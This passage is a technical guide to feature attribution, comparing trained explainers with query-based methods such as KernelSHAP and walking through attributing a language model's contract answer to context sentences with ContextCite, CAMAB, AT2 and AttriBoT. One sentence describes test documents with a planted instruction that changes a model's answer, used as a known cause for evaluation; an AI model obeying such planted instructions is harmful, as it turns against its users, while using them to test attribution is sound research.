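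In another test, Schinagl and colleagues used explainers on a classifier with a different patch size from the one used in training. The difference between the insertion and deletion scores fell by 9% in one direction and 5.5% in the other. After three refinement steps, the difference was higher than the original explainer had achieved without refinement. These are averages over correctly classified images, so they wouldn't reveal a new shortcut that affects only one class. The results suggest that an old explainer is a good starting point for retraining, which would reduce T, though the test didn't measure by how much.

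One training run can sometimes serve several models. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* trains an ImageNet classifier with and without the ability to produce attributions and calculates the difference between the two sets of weights. Adding that difference to another classifier's weights gives it the same ability. This worked for ten classifiers that all started from the same pretrained network.

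The training labels took 500 evaluations per image. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so labelling all of them takes as many evaluations as 1.28 million explanations at that setting. Divided among ten classifiers, that is 128,000 explanations each, not counting the training itself. The transferred attributions were somewhat less accurate than those from classifiers trained on attributions for their own data, with a rank correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.24. The method also changes the weights of the model it explains, so it can't be used to explain a model that has to stay unchanged. This change lowered average accuracy from 89.0% to 88.6%.

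### Deadlines

A time limit on each explanation can justify training an explainer even when the number of explanations is below the break-even point. Suppose an application must explain each of 500 images within one second. Based on the CIFAR-10 times, training FastSHAP takes 467 more minutes of computing than running KernelSHAP on all 500, or about 56 extra seconds per image. But KernelSHAP takes 27 seconds per image on one processor, so it can't meet the deadline.

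Using fewer masks doesn't solve the problem, because one second allows only about 90 evaluations at 11 milliseconds each. Removing each patch once takes 197, so the user would have to merge patches. The user could instead divide the evaluations between about 28 processors, but they must all be available whenever an image arrives. With gradient access, GradCAM takes 23 milliseconds and needs no training.

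Querying is better when the first explanation is needed soon, such as in an investigation that has to report the same day, even if the team expects to train an explainer later. On the same hardware, KernelSHAP could explain about 1,529 CIFAR-10 images before FastSHAP finished training. The team can later use the query results as training labels if it uses the same value function.

If an application's inputs are known in advance, it can compute the explanations overnight and store them. The deadline then applies only to looking them up, so whether to train an explainer depends on the ordinary break-even number.

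### Choosing between querying and training

When more than one row of the table applies, the highest one takes precedence.

| Situation | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The target is a set of decision trees and you have its structure | TreeSHAP | It computes exact values in polynomial time |
| There are about 12 features and the target is cheap to run | Evaluate every mask | 4,096 evaluations give exact values |
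| You have gradients and a gradient-based score answers your question | GradCAM or integrated gradients | An explainer may need hundreds of thousands of uses to pay off, if it ever does |
| You need the first results before training could finish | Query | Training delays the first explanation by hours |
| Each explanation has a time limit that querying can't meet | Train an explainer | Speed may be worth the extra cost, even below break-even |
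| You pay per query, conditional scores suit your purpose and the terms allow a surrogate | Train a surrogate, and add an explainer if you need many explanations | The surrogate saves the queries and the explainer saves computing time |
| You have a fixed set of at least several hundred inputs and can run the target yourself | Query each input moderately, then train on the results | This can give lower error for the same computation |
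| The target will change before you reach the break-even number | Query | Each update requires new training |
| The target is stable and you need several times the break-even number | Train an explainer | The margin covers tuning, failed runs and errors in the estimate |
| You expect to need about the break-even number or fewer | Query | It costs no more and adds no training error |

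## Checking a trained explainer and falling back on queries

A trained explainer can have a low average error and still give some inputs badly wrong scores. Suppose its squared error is 0.001 for 95% of inputs and 0.05 for the other 5%. The average is about 0.0035, which may look acceptable, but one explanation in twenty has an error about 14 times the average. Training does little to prevent this because it minimises the average error, which rare inputs hardly affect.

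Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained an explainer for a classifier of Yelp reviews. Its squared error averaged 0.11 but was 0.31 on a pizza restaurant review that the classifier had labelled negative. According to an attribution that took much more computation, the words "not amazing" contributed to that label. The explainer instead highlighted "Better than", which came from a compliment. Someone who saw only this explanation might conclude that the classifier had misread the review.

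Nothing in the explainer's output warns the reader about such a case, whereas permutation sampling provides a standard error for every score.

### New inputs and updated models

An explainer learns from past inputs and one version of the target model, so its errors can grow when the inputs or the model change. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) measured the effects of both kinds of change using payment transactions, but computed each explanation afresh from the model's internals instead of using a trained explainer. The model was an isolation forest, which flags a transaction as suspicious if a few random splits separate it from the rest. Ozechi trained it on the earliest 60% of the data and divided the rest into four consecutive periods. In each period, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution from the training data, but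 tests detected no change in how the features related to fraud.

To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced its five highest-scoring features with typical values and measured how much the model's output changed. For the unchanged model, the average change fell from 3.49% in the first period to 3.17% in the last, a relative drop of 9.1%. This may overstate the loss of accuracy, because the top five features' share of total importance also fell, from 18% to 17%, so replacing them would have changed the output less even if every score had been right.

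Ozechi then retrained the forest on newer data and tested the old model's explanations on the new model. Replacing the features that the old explanations ranked highest changed the new model's output 72% to 77% as much as replacing those ranked highest by its own explanations. That was still about 14 to 16 times the effect of replacing five random features, and the gap between the old and new explanations didn't widen over time. An explainer that perfectly reproduced the old model's scores would fall short by about as much on this data, and any training errors would add to the shortfall.

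The image tests by Schinagl and colleagues also suggest moderate average losses. Moving explainers between two classifiers produced the losses of 5.5% and 9% mentioned earlier, or about 8% and 11.5% on a measure that also accounts for the size of each attribution. MDA, which optimises a separate map for every image, lost 14% and 24% on the original measure. Outdated explanations are therefore also a problem for query-based methods if someone reuses stored results after an update. The averages can also hide specific failures, such as the old explainer missing the white-circle shortcut.

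Evidence on new kinds of input is mixed. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* tests an ImageNet explainer on ten other image datasets without further training. On average, the explainer did better than the paper's zero-shot baseline on all four measures, but it did worse than the paper's transfer method in 37 of 40 comparisons.

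*Beyond Surface Alignment* reports a more encouraging result for text. Scores from a trained explainer helped adapt a classifier of sentence pairs to a new task, recognising paraphrases. The classifier reached 68.0% accuracy, higher than with scores from KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks. The explainer's scores were more useful for this task even though they were less accurate than KernelSHAP's, as measured by how much the classifier's performance dropped when the most important words were masked.

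### Measuring the error with two estimates

Exact Shapley values are rarely available for checking an explainer. A query-based estimate can replace them, but it has its own errors, so comparing the explainer with a single estimate overstates the explainer's error. Using two independent, unbiased estimates avoids this.

Let p be the explainer's score for a feature and φ the true Shapley value. The two estimates are a = φ + e₁ and b = φ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are their errors. Multiplying the explainer's differences from the two estimates gives

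$$(p-a)(p-b) = (p-\phi)^2 - (p-\phi)(e_1+e_2) + e_1e_2$$

The errors are unbiased, so the middle term averages zero. They are also independent, so their product averages zero. This leaves (p − φ)², the explainer's squared error. Squaring the difference between p and a single estimate would instead give, on average, (p − φ)² plus the variance of that estimate.

In the three-feature census example, schooling's Shapley value is 0.4, and a single random order estimates it as 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability. Suppose the explainer predicts 0.46. The four possible pairs of estimates are equally likely:

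| Estimate a | Estimate b | Product of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.16 × (−0.04) = −0.0064 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | (−0.04) × 0.16 = −0.0064 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (−0.04) × (−0.04) = 0.0016 |

The average is 0.0036, which is 0.06². Squaring the difference from one estimate would give an average of 0.0136, nearly four times the true figure.

Whole explanations can be checked by adding up the products for all the features of an input, then averaging these totals over a sample of inputs. The same estimates can be used to measure the size of the true scores, because the average of a × b is φ². Dividing the first average by the second gives the relative squared error. For schooling, this is 0.0036 ÷ 0.16 = 0.0225, or an error of 15%.

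Individual products can be negative, so the result means little for a single pair. In this example the products have a standard deviation of 0.013, and averaging them over 100 similar people gives a standard error of 0.0013. Using ten orders for each estimate would reduce that to about 0.0003 but would take 2,000 orders. Using the same 2,000 orders on 1,000 people, with one order per estimate, gives a standard error of 0.0004. This is slightly noisier but covers ten times as many people, which is better for finding errors that affect only a few of them.

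For the photograph with 196 patches, two orders take 393 evaluations. Checking 200 such photographs takes 78,600 evaluations, about as many as 32 KernelSHAP explanations at the default setting.

The two estimates must be independent, so the second can't come from reversing the order used for the first. In the census example, one direction always gives schooling 0.3 and the other 0.5, so the product is always −0.0064, which is impossible for a squared error. Reusing the same random seed makes the two estimates equal, which raises the average product to 0.0136. If the target's outputs are random, the two estimates also need separate runs of the target on the grey image.

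A bias that both estimates share is harder to notice. For example, an explainer trained on occlusion scores would appear to have no error when checked against two more occlusion scores, even if all three overstate schooling's attribution by 0.1. Permutation sampling is therefore safer than KernelSHAP with few masks. The estimates must also use the explainer's value function. If a surrogate supplied the training values, running the check on the surrogate measures the explainer's error but not the surrogate's.

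Someone who needs to check one important explanation can use more than two orders for that input. With m orders, the average product over all pairs of different orders works out as

$$(p-\bar a)^2 - \frac{s^2}{m}$$

where ā is the average of the m estimates and s² is their sample variance. The subtracted term is the squared standard error of ā. By this stage the user has a query-based attribution for the input anyway, and can report that instead.

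### Checking the total

Shapley values sum to the difference between the target's output for the complete input and its output with every feature removed. Comparing the explainer's total with this difference takes almost no queries, because the user usually has the first output already. If removed features are always replaced with the same fixed values, the second output is the same for every explanation and needs only one query.

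Comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference between the model's outputs for the full and empty records catches mistakes such as explaining the wrong class or mixing up probabilities and log-odds. It can also reveal a model update. For example, if a new version of the census classifier lowers one person's probability from 0.8 to 0.6 while the empty record still gives 0.2, the attributions should now sum to 0.4. An old explainer that returns 0.4, 0.2 and 0 gives a sum of 0.6.

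A wrong total also sets a minimum for the error. If the total is off by g and there are d features, the squared errors add up to at least g²/d. The early FastSHAP scores described above, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.01, fell short by 0.09, so the minimum was 0.0027, and their squared errors summed to 0.0051.

A correct total is much weaker evidence, because errors in the individual scores can cancel. Scores of 0.2 for schooling and 0.4 for hours add up to the correct total of 0.6, even though the correct scores are 0.4 for schooling and 0.2 for hours.

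Checking that the scores sum to the right total is uninformative once a method normalises them, because even random numbers will then pass. For example, if the required total is 0.6, FastSHAP's correction turns random scores of 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5 into 0.2, −0.2 and 0.6, which pass the check. The check is also uninformative for CXPlain and RoPE-LIME, which rescale their scores to sum to one.

Checking the total of the raw scores before the correction is useful only if the training loss penalised errors in that total. When FastSHAP applies its correction during training, adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the corrected scores and the loss unchanged, so the raw total can drift without making the corrected scores less accurate. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a small penalty for wrong totals to the training loss. A large error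 in the raw total for a new input then suggests that the explainer's scores for that input are unreliable.

### Selective explanations

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use a trained explainer for most inputs and query the target only where the explainer seems unreliable. They tested this on four datasets: Adult (the 12-feature census data), News (online articles with 58 features), Yelp reviews, and Toxigen (texts that a classifier labels as toxic or harmless). They took 4,000 inputs from each, using half for training and a quarter each for calibration and testing. They trained the explainers on attributions based on 12 sampled orders. For text, the explainers take the classifier's own embeddings as input, so a customer of a closed model would need a different design.

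The system needs a way to predict which explanations are wrong, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose two. One of these, deep uncertainty, measures how much explainers trained with different random seeds disagree, by computing the variance of their scores for each feature and averaging over the features. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 20 explainers, which takes more training but no more queries, as with CXPlain's uncertainty estimates. Deep uncertainty can't detect a mistake that all 20 share, such as one caused by biased labels.

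Learned uncertainty comes from a second network trained to predict the explainer's squared error from the input. The true error is unknown, so the network is trained on the squared difference between the explainer's scores and a query-based estimate. As in the census example, this difference includes the estimate's variance. The network may therefore flag inputs whose scores are hard to estimate by querying, even if the explainer handles them well. Taking two estimates and multiplying their differences from the explainer's scores would remove this effect on average, but it requires more queries and gives noisier training data.

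The user chooses the coverage, which is the share of inputs that keep the explainer's scores. The threshold is the matching quantile of uncertainty on the calibration inputs. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 80% coverage, the threshold is the 800th lowest uncertainty value, and any new input with higher uncertainty falls back on queries.

The table gives the average squared error for all test inputs and for the half judged safest. The last column is calculated from the other two.

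| Dataset | All inputs | Half judged safest | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

The selection worked well on Adult and Toxigen, where the half judged riskier had about eight times the error of the other half. It worked less well on News, where the riskier half had 1.6 times the error and trusting only the safer half would reduce the average error by about a fifth. For both text classifiers, ranking inputs by learned uncertainty worked almost as well as ranking them by their actual errors.

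The reference for the text results is KernelSHAP with just over 8,000 masks. Yang and colleagues got noticeably different rankings between runs at about that setting. Part of the error measured on Yelp may therefore come from noise in the reference, and an uncertainty measure that predicts this noise would look better than it is.

Attributions with low squared error can also rank the features poorly. On some datasets, the inputs with the highest squared errors weren't the ones with the worst rankings. Someone who mainly needs the ranking could train the learned uncertainty model to predict rank correlation instead.

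### Mixing trained and queried scores

When an input falls back on queries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues keep the explainer's scores and mix them with the queried ones:

$$\text{final score} = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)a$$

Here p is the explainer's score and a is the queried one. To set the weight λ, they group the calibration inputs by uncertainty and use a second query-based estimate, b, in place of the unknown true score. In each group, they choose the λ that brings the mixture closest to b. Their solution can be rearranged as

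$$1-\lambda = \frac{\text{average of } (p-a)(p-b)}{\text{average of } (p-a)^2}$$

The numerator is the two-estimate check from earlier, so the weight on the queried scores is the explainer's squared error divided by the sum of that error and the queried scores' variance. For schooling, this is 0.0036 ÷ 0.0136, or about 0.26. Mixing 74% of the explainer's score with 26% of the score from one order gives an expected squared error of 0.0026, compared with 0.0036 for the explainer alone and 0.01 for a single order. The two estimates must come from separate runs, because using one run for both would set λ to zero and discard the explainer's scores.

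The mixture was most useful when the queried scores were poor. For the tabular data, the queried scores came from KernelSHAP with only 32 masks, too few to determine the scores of the 58 features in News. On News and Toxigen, replacing the explainer's scores with the queried ones raised the error, while mixing the two reduced it. On Adult and Yelp, the queried scores were better than the explainer's, and the mixture was better than either.

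Falling back on 12 sampled orders for 20% of Yelp reviews raised the rank correlation with the reference from 0.2 to more than 0.3, a large relative improvement but still a poor ranking. The explainer was trained on only 2,000 reviews, whereas Yang and colleagues trained theirs on 20,000. Fallback can correct some of a weak explainer's errors, but more training data might help more.

If each fallback takes n evaluations and the coverage is α, the average number of model runs per explanation is

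$$1 + n(1-\alpha)$$

where the 1 is the explainer's own pass. For a text of 100 tokens, 12 orders take 1,201 evaluations. If 20% of inputs fall back, the average is 1 + 0.2 × 1,201, or about 241. For the photograph with 196 patches, 12 orders take 2,353 evaluations and the average is about 472.

The formula can also be solved for the coverage that a given budget allows. With an average budget of 300 runs per photograph, about 12.7% of photographs can fall back on queries. Each of those still takes all 2,353 evaluations, so an application with a strict deadline may have to show the explainer's scores first and correct them later.

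Setting the weights also takes extra queries, but only for calibration inputs above the threshold. If 20% of 1,000 calibration texts fall back, each of those 200 texts needs two sets of 12 orders. At 100 tokens per text, that is about 480,000 evaluations in total.

### A checking procedure

These checks fit together as follows:

1. Set aside inputs that played no part in training. Include recent ones, and take extra from any rare group that matters, such as applicants with unusual work histories.
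2. Make two independent permutation-sampling estimates for each input, using the explainer's value function.
3. Calculate the average product of the differences, with its standard error, for each group separately. To combine the groups, weight them by how common they are in use.
4. Compare the result with the largest error you can accept. If a group fails, query its inputs or retrain the explainer with more of them.
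5. Set an uncertainty threshold on separate calibration inputs, and test the final scores, including those that fall back, on inputs that didn't influence the threshold or the weights.
6. In use, record the share of inputs above the threshold and, if the scores aren't normalised, the gap in their total.
7. Repeat the two-estimate check with new queries after every model update, and at regular intervals if the provider can change the model without notice.

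If a threshold set to flag 20% of inputs starts flagging 35%, the target is probably receiving new kinds of input. But the share flagged can easily stay the same when the target model is updated. Deep uncertainty depends only on the input and the stored explainers, so an update to the target doesn't affect it. The same is true of learned uncertainty unless it uses the target's embeddings.

Passing the check doesn't make every explanation reliable. If 2% of inputs get badly wrong scores, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. With 300 inputs, the chance falls to about 0.2%. An explanation that could affect somebody's loan or job is worth computing by querying the model directly, whatever the explainer's average error. However, a provider with a stake in the result may make query-based attributions misleading.

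### Accurate scores and better decisions

Accurate attribution scores may still not help the people who read them. In an April 2026 audit of Shapley benchmarks, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained explainers for eight value functions and tested them on five datasets about risks such as fraud and loan default. They then asked 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, to judge cases with or without an explanation, which produced 3,735 reviews. Everyone saw the model's risk score, and the explanations added the four features with the largest attributions.

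Most of the explainers were fairly accurate. For six of the eight value functions, the explainer agreed with a many-sample run of KernelSHAP on the top feature in 80% to 90% of cases. The share was 63% for the conditional value function and 53% for the one that fills gaps from a counterfactual, which is an altered record with a different prediction.

None of the eight types of explanation reliably made people's decisions more accurate, but several made people more confident. Compared with no explanation, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 58% higher with conditional explanations and 55% higher with counterfactual ones, the two types that the explainers had estimated least accurately. Explanations based on an all-zeros baseline were among the most accurately estimated, but participants rated them the least clear.

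Standard quality measures didn't predict these reactions either. Confidence was lower with explanations that concentrated importance on fewer features, although researchers often assume such explanations are easier to understand. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations could encourage people to rely too much on a model without improving their decisions.

The audit compared value functions but didn't vary the explainer's accuracy with the value function fixed, so it can't show how much analysts would benefit from more accurate estimates. It also doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from explanations. With the best-performing explanation type, the odds of a correct decision were 19% higher than with no explanation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% lower to 74% higher. A company that wants explanations to improve its analysts' decisions would have to measure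 whether those decisions are correct, because in the audit, asking analysts how confident they felt would have favoured the conditional and counterfactual explanations.

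## Worked case: attributing a language model's answer to its context

Suppose a company gives a language model a supply contract and asks when delivery is due. The contract has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, or about 3,000 tokens. The model answers "14 March", and the company wants to know which of the 100 sentences led to that answer.

Here, a sentence counts as having led to the answer if removing it makes the answer less likely. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this contributive attribution and distinguishes it from corroborative attribution, which looks for sentences that support the answer. If the model mistook the payment date for the delivery date, the sentence about payment led to the answer without supporting it. Conversely, a model that learned a fact in training may give the same answer without the document, so a sentence that states the fact can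 score close to zero.

The simplest method is occlusion, which papers on language models usually call leave-one-out. For this contract it takes 101 runs, one with the full text and 100 that each leave out a different sentence.

### ContextCite: regression on random removals

ContextCite needs only 32 runs in its smallest published setting. It works as follows:

1. Make 32 shortened contracts, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
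2. For each one, use teacher forcing to find the probability that the model would give its original answer.
3. Convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear formula better.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

Ordinary regression can't determine 100 coefficients from 32 results. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients:

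$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(g_j - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

Here g_j is the log-odds in run j, v_ji is 1 if that run keeps sentence i and 0 otherwise, b is a constant, and λ is 0.01. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, which works well when only a few sentences matter. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the document's 98 sentences accounted for most of the variation in the log-odds. In theory, the number of runs needed grows with k log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total. Doubling the contract to 200 sentences would therefore require only about 15% more runs if k stayed the same.

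Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the answer's log-probability fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. The number of runs it saves over leave-one-out depends on the length of the document. The Wikipedia articles in the tests averaged 166 sentences, so leave-one-out would take 167 runs. The news articles averaged 32 sentences, so the two methods would take about the same number of runs.

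A separate test used documents with a planted instruction that changed the model's answer, so the cause was known. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, although some of the test sets had only about 20 examples.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that attribution takes 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. The shortened documents are on average half as long as the original, so the 32 runs process closer to 16 times as many tokens. The runs can happen in parallel, and the same runs can be used for every sentence of a long answer, because each one gives the probability of every token in the answer.

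Attributing one sentence of an answer holds the earlier sentences fixed, which can hide a source. Suppose the model wrote "Delivery is due on 14 March. That is a Saturday." The second sentence follows from the first, so removing the date from the contract may hardly change the second sentence's probability. The same problem affects reasoning models if the hidden reasoning stays fixed while the document changes.

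Any linear formula has difficulty with repeated information. Suppose both clause 4 and an appendix give the delivery date, and the log-odds of "14 March" are 4 if either is present and −2 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. With enough random removals and no penalty, regression gives each a score of 3, so it finds both. But its formula predicts log-odds of 5.5 with both copies, 2.5 with one and −0.5 with neither, each off by 1.5. To detect such errors, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few runs and checking how well the formula predicts them.

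### CAMAB: choosing each removal from earlier results

ContextCite chooses all its removals in advance. CAMAB, which Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) present in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, uses the results so far to choose the next one. A bandit method divides a limited number of trials among options with uncertain payoffs, like a gambler deciding which slot machines to play. CAMAB treats each sentence as an option:

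1. Start with the same rough estimate for every sentence's contribution, a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Draw one random value for each sentence from the current estimates.
3. Keep the sentences with positive values, remove the others, and find the average log-probability per token of the original answer.
4. Update the estimates and return to step 2 until the budget runs out. The final means are the scores.

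The update in step 4 is a linear regression that also keeps track of its own uncertainty. After t runs, the means are

$$\hat\mu_t = B_t^{-1}\,\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{s=1}^{t} v_s x_s, \qquad B_t = I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s x_s^{\top}$$

where x_s lists which sentences run s kept (with an extra 1 for the constant), v_s is the resulting log-probability, and σ² is the assumed noise, set to 0.01. The inverse of B_t gives the uncertainty for the next random draw. The first run removes about half the sentences at random, as ContextCite does. Later runs usually keep the sentences that seem to help, while the doubtful ones continue to come and go.

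Pan and colleagues compared CAMAB with KernelSHAP on HotpotQA, using Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how far the answer's average log-probability fell when they removed the top-ranked sentence or the top five. A larger drop is better.

| Runs | CAMAB, top sentence | SHAP, top sentence | CAMAB, top five | SHAP, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.501 | 0.265 | 0.647 | 0.414 |
| 40 | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
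| 60 | 0.526 | 0.509 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| 100 | 0.526 | 0.520 | 0.730 | 0.747 |

CAMAB's advantage over SHAP is large at 20 runs and small at 60. By 100 runs, SHAP is slightly better at finding the top five. On news summaries, the two methods are already nearly equal at 40 runs.

Pan and colleagues also tested CAMAB on 200 HotpotQA questions for which people had marked the sentences needed for the answer. With 40 runs, CAMAB's top sentence was a marked one 78% of the time, compared with 68% for SHAP and 5.5% for random scores. The paper doesn't compare these methods with leave-one-out, which would have taken at most 41 runs because none of the documents had more than 40 segments. The test therefore doesn't show that a bandit method is better than removing each sentence once.

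CAMAB also did better than ContextCite in nearly all the published comparisons. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found ContextCite better than KernelSHAP, especially with few runs, but Pan and colleagues found KernelSHAP better in most tests with 40 runs. Someone choosing between these two could try both on a few documents and see which method's top sentences change the answer more when removed.

CAMAB needs each result before it can choose the next removal. With 100 runs, it took 33.9 seconds per question, slightly less than SHAP's 36.9, because it sent shorter prompts. SHAP and ContextCite can send their prompts in parallel, so they could finish much sooner on an interface that allows it.

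### Which outputs the two methods need

According to Pan and colleagues, ContextCite needs the model's full logits, which are the raw scores for every token in its vocabulary, so they ran it on a local machine. CAMAB used only token log-probabilities from commercial interfaces. But ContextCite's published algorithm needs only the probability of the original answer. If ℓ is the answer's total log-probability, then

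$$\text{log-odds} = \ell - \ln\!\big(1 - e^{\ell}\big)$$

For an answer with probability 0.9, ℓ is −0.105 and the log-odds are 2.197. For a long answer with a tiny probability, the last term is close to zero, so the log-odds almost equal ℓ. "Logit" can mean either log-odds or a model's raw scores, which may explain the confusion. ContextCite's released program may use the raw scores, since it runs the model locally, but the method doesn't depend on them.

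Both methods need log-probabilities for an answer the user supplies. Pan and colleagues name OpenAI among the providers that return token log-probabilities, but OpenAI's main chat interface doesn't score supplied answers. In practice, both methods therefore need an open-weight model, run locally or by a host that scores supplied text. A single-token answer, such as "yes", is an exception because its probability usually appears among the listed alternatives.

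### AT2: learning which attention heads to trust

If the company has the model's weights, it can score the contract's sentences without rerunning the model. Averaging the attention weights across the model's attention heads gives each sentence a score quickly, but the scores are unreliable. In the ContextCite tests, this method came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

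AT2, from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns how much weight to give each head. Training takes five steps:

1. Collect 2,000 documents with questions, and have the model answer them.
2. For each answer, record how much attention every head pays to each part of the document.
3. Make 32 random removals for each document and find the log-odds of the original answer after each one, which takes 64,000 forward passes in total.
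4. Give every head a coefficient, and score each part of the document by multiplying each head's attention to it by that head's coefficient and adding the results.
5. Adjust the coefficients until the total score of the parts left in place correlates as closely as possible with the log-odds.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so AT2 learns 1,024 numbers. To see what they do, take a model with only two heads, and suppose AT2 gives head A a coefficient of 2 and head B a coefficient of 0.1:

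| | Attention from A | Attention from B | Average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.605 |
| Clause 9 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.310 | 0.100 |

The average ranks clause 9 first, but AT2 ranks clause 4 first because it learned from the removals that head B's attention is a weak predictor of what affects the answer.

Training optimises a correlation, so it fixes the relative sizes of the scores but not their scale. A score of 0.605 for clause 4 doesn't mean that removing the clause lowers the log-odds by 0.605. The coefficients carry over well to new material. AT2 trained on a general collection of instructions did about as well as AT2 trained on the target task, and coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

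For a new answer, AT2 only has to combine attention weights the model has already computed. Fast implementations of attention often don't store these weights, but even when AT2 has to recompute them, it takes less than half the time of one forward pass. Counting an attribution as half a pass, AT2 breaks even against m passes per answer after 64,000 ÷ (m − 0.5) answers:

| Alternative | Forward passes per answer | AT2's break-even number |
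|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 32 removals | 32 | 2,032 |
| ContextCite, 64 removals | 64 | 1,008 |
| Leave-one-out on the 100-sentence contract | 101 | 637 |
| ContextCite, 128 removals | 128 | 502 |
| ContextCite, 256 removals | 256 | 250 |

The relevant row for comparison is the one with the same accuracy as AT2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe AT2 as comparable to fitting a separate regression for each answer with a substantial number of removals, so for a user who needs that accuracy, the break-even number is probably well below 2,032. The table doesn't include the work of generating the 2,000 training answers.

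The AT2 paper also tests a gradient method, which needs no training. It takes the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to each token's embedding and adds up the absolute values within each sentence. AT2 was consistently more accurate. It was also about eight times faster than a backward pass, which implies that a backward pass takes about as long as four forward passes. If the gradient method needs one forward and one backward pass per answer, AT2 makes up for its training time only after about 14,000 answers, so accuracy is the main reason to prefer it for fewer answers.

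*AT2*, Cohen-Wang's page for the software package, offers trained coefficients for a few popular models, including Phi-4-mini, so many users won't have to train AT2 themselves. With these coefficients, AT2 uses less compute than ContextCite even for the first answer. A company that has fine-tuned one of the models should first compare AT2's scores with the effects of actually removing parts of the context on a few documents, because fine-tuning may change what the attention heads do.

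AT2 can also attribute a reasoning model's answer to its written working. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In the contract example, the company could use AT2 to find the line in the working that the answer came from, then trace that line back to a clause.

### AttriBoT: making leave-one-out cheaper

Access to the weights also makes it possible to speed up leave-one-out. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways of doing this.

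One way to reduce the computation is to reuse earlier results. For each token, a language model computes keys and values that depend only on that token and the text before it. If the company removes sentence 60, the stored keys and values for the first 59 sentences are still correct, so the model has to recompute only the rest. On average this avoids half the computation without changing the scores, apart from rounding. The measured speed-up was about 1.6 times.

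AttriBoT can also score paragraphs before sentences. For the contract, it first removes each of the ten paragraphs in turn, which takes 11 runs, including one on the full text. It then keeps only the two highest-scoring paragraphs and removes their 20 sentences one at a time, which takes another 21 runs on a much shorter text. The two stages process about 42,000 tokens of contract, compared with 300,000 for ordinary leave-one-out. On HotpotQA, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. However, if two paragraphs give the delivery date, AttriBoT may discard both.

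The largest savings come from scoring the answer with a smaller model. RoPE-LIME also does this, but its tests didn't show whether the small model's scores were right for the large model. Liu and colleagues checked this by computing leave-one-out scores for the same answers with Llama 70B and smaller Llama models. The correlation with the 70B model's scores was 0.94 for an 8B model and 0.88 for a 1B model. This is good evidence that a small model can stand in for a larger one from the same family, trained on similar data, but it doesn't show that Llama can stand in for a closed model from another company.

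The 8B model can also just narrow down the candidates. Its ten highest-ranked sentences included 85% of those with unusually high scores under the 70B model. The 70B model can then score only those ten, in a contract a tenth as long.

Combining these methods made attribution more than 300 times faster than ordinary leave-one-out, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. At that speed the scores are approximate, but they were closer to the 70B model's leave-one-out scores than earlier methods' scores were.

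### What the same task costs with text only

If the model returns only text, the company has to estimate each probability by counting how many replies say "14 March". Pan and colleagues leave attribution from text alone as an open problem, so the company can predict the price of this approach more easily than its accuracy.

As given earlier, GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, 10 cents per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Assume the question adds 50 tokens to the contract and each reply takes 200, including reasoning. With half the contract's sentences removed, the prompt is then 1,550 tokens long.

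| Removals | Replies | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 random removals, 1 reply each | 3,200 | $16.30 | $15–16 |
| 320 random removals, 10 replies each | 3,200 | $16.30 | $7.80 |
| 32 random removals, 100 replies each | 3,200 | $16.30 | $7.00 |
| Each sentence in turn, 100 replies each | 10,100 | $81.20 | $23.50 |
| Each paragraph, then the sentences of the best two, 100 replies each | 3,200 | $15.10 | $6.90 |

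If the interface could score a supplied answer at the same input price, ContextCite's 32 runs would cost about 10 cents.

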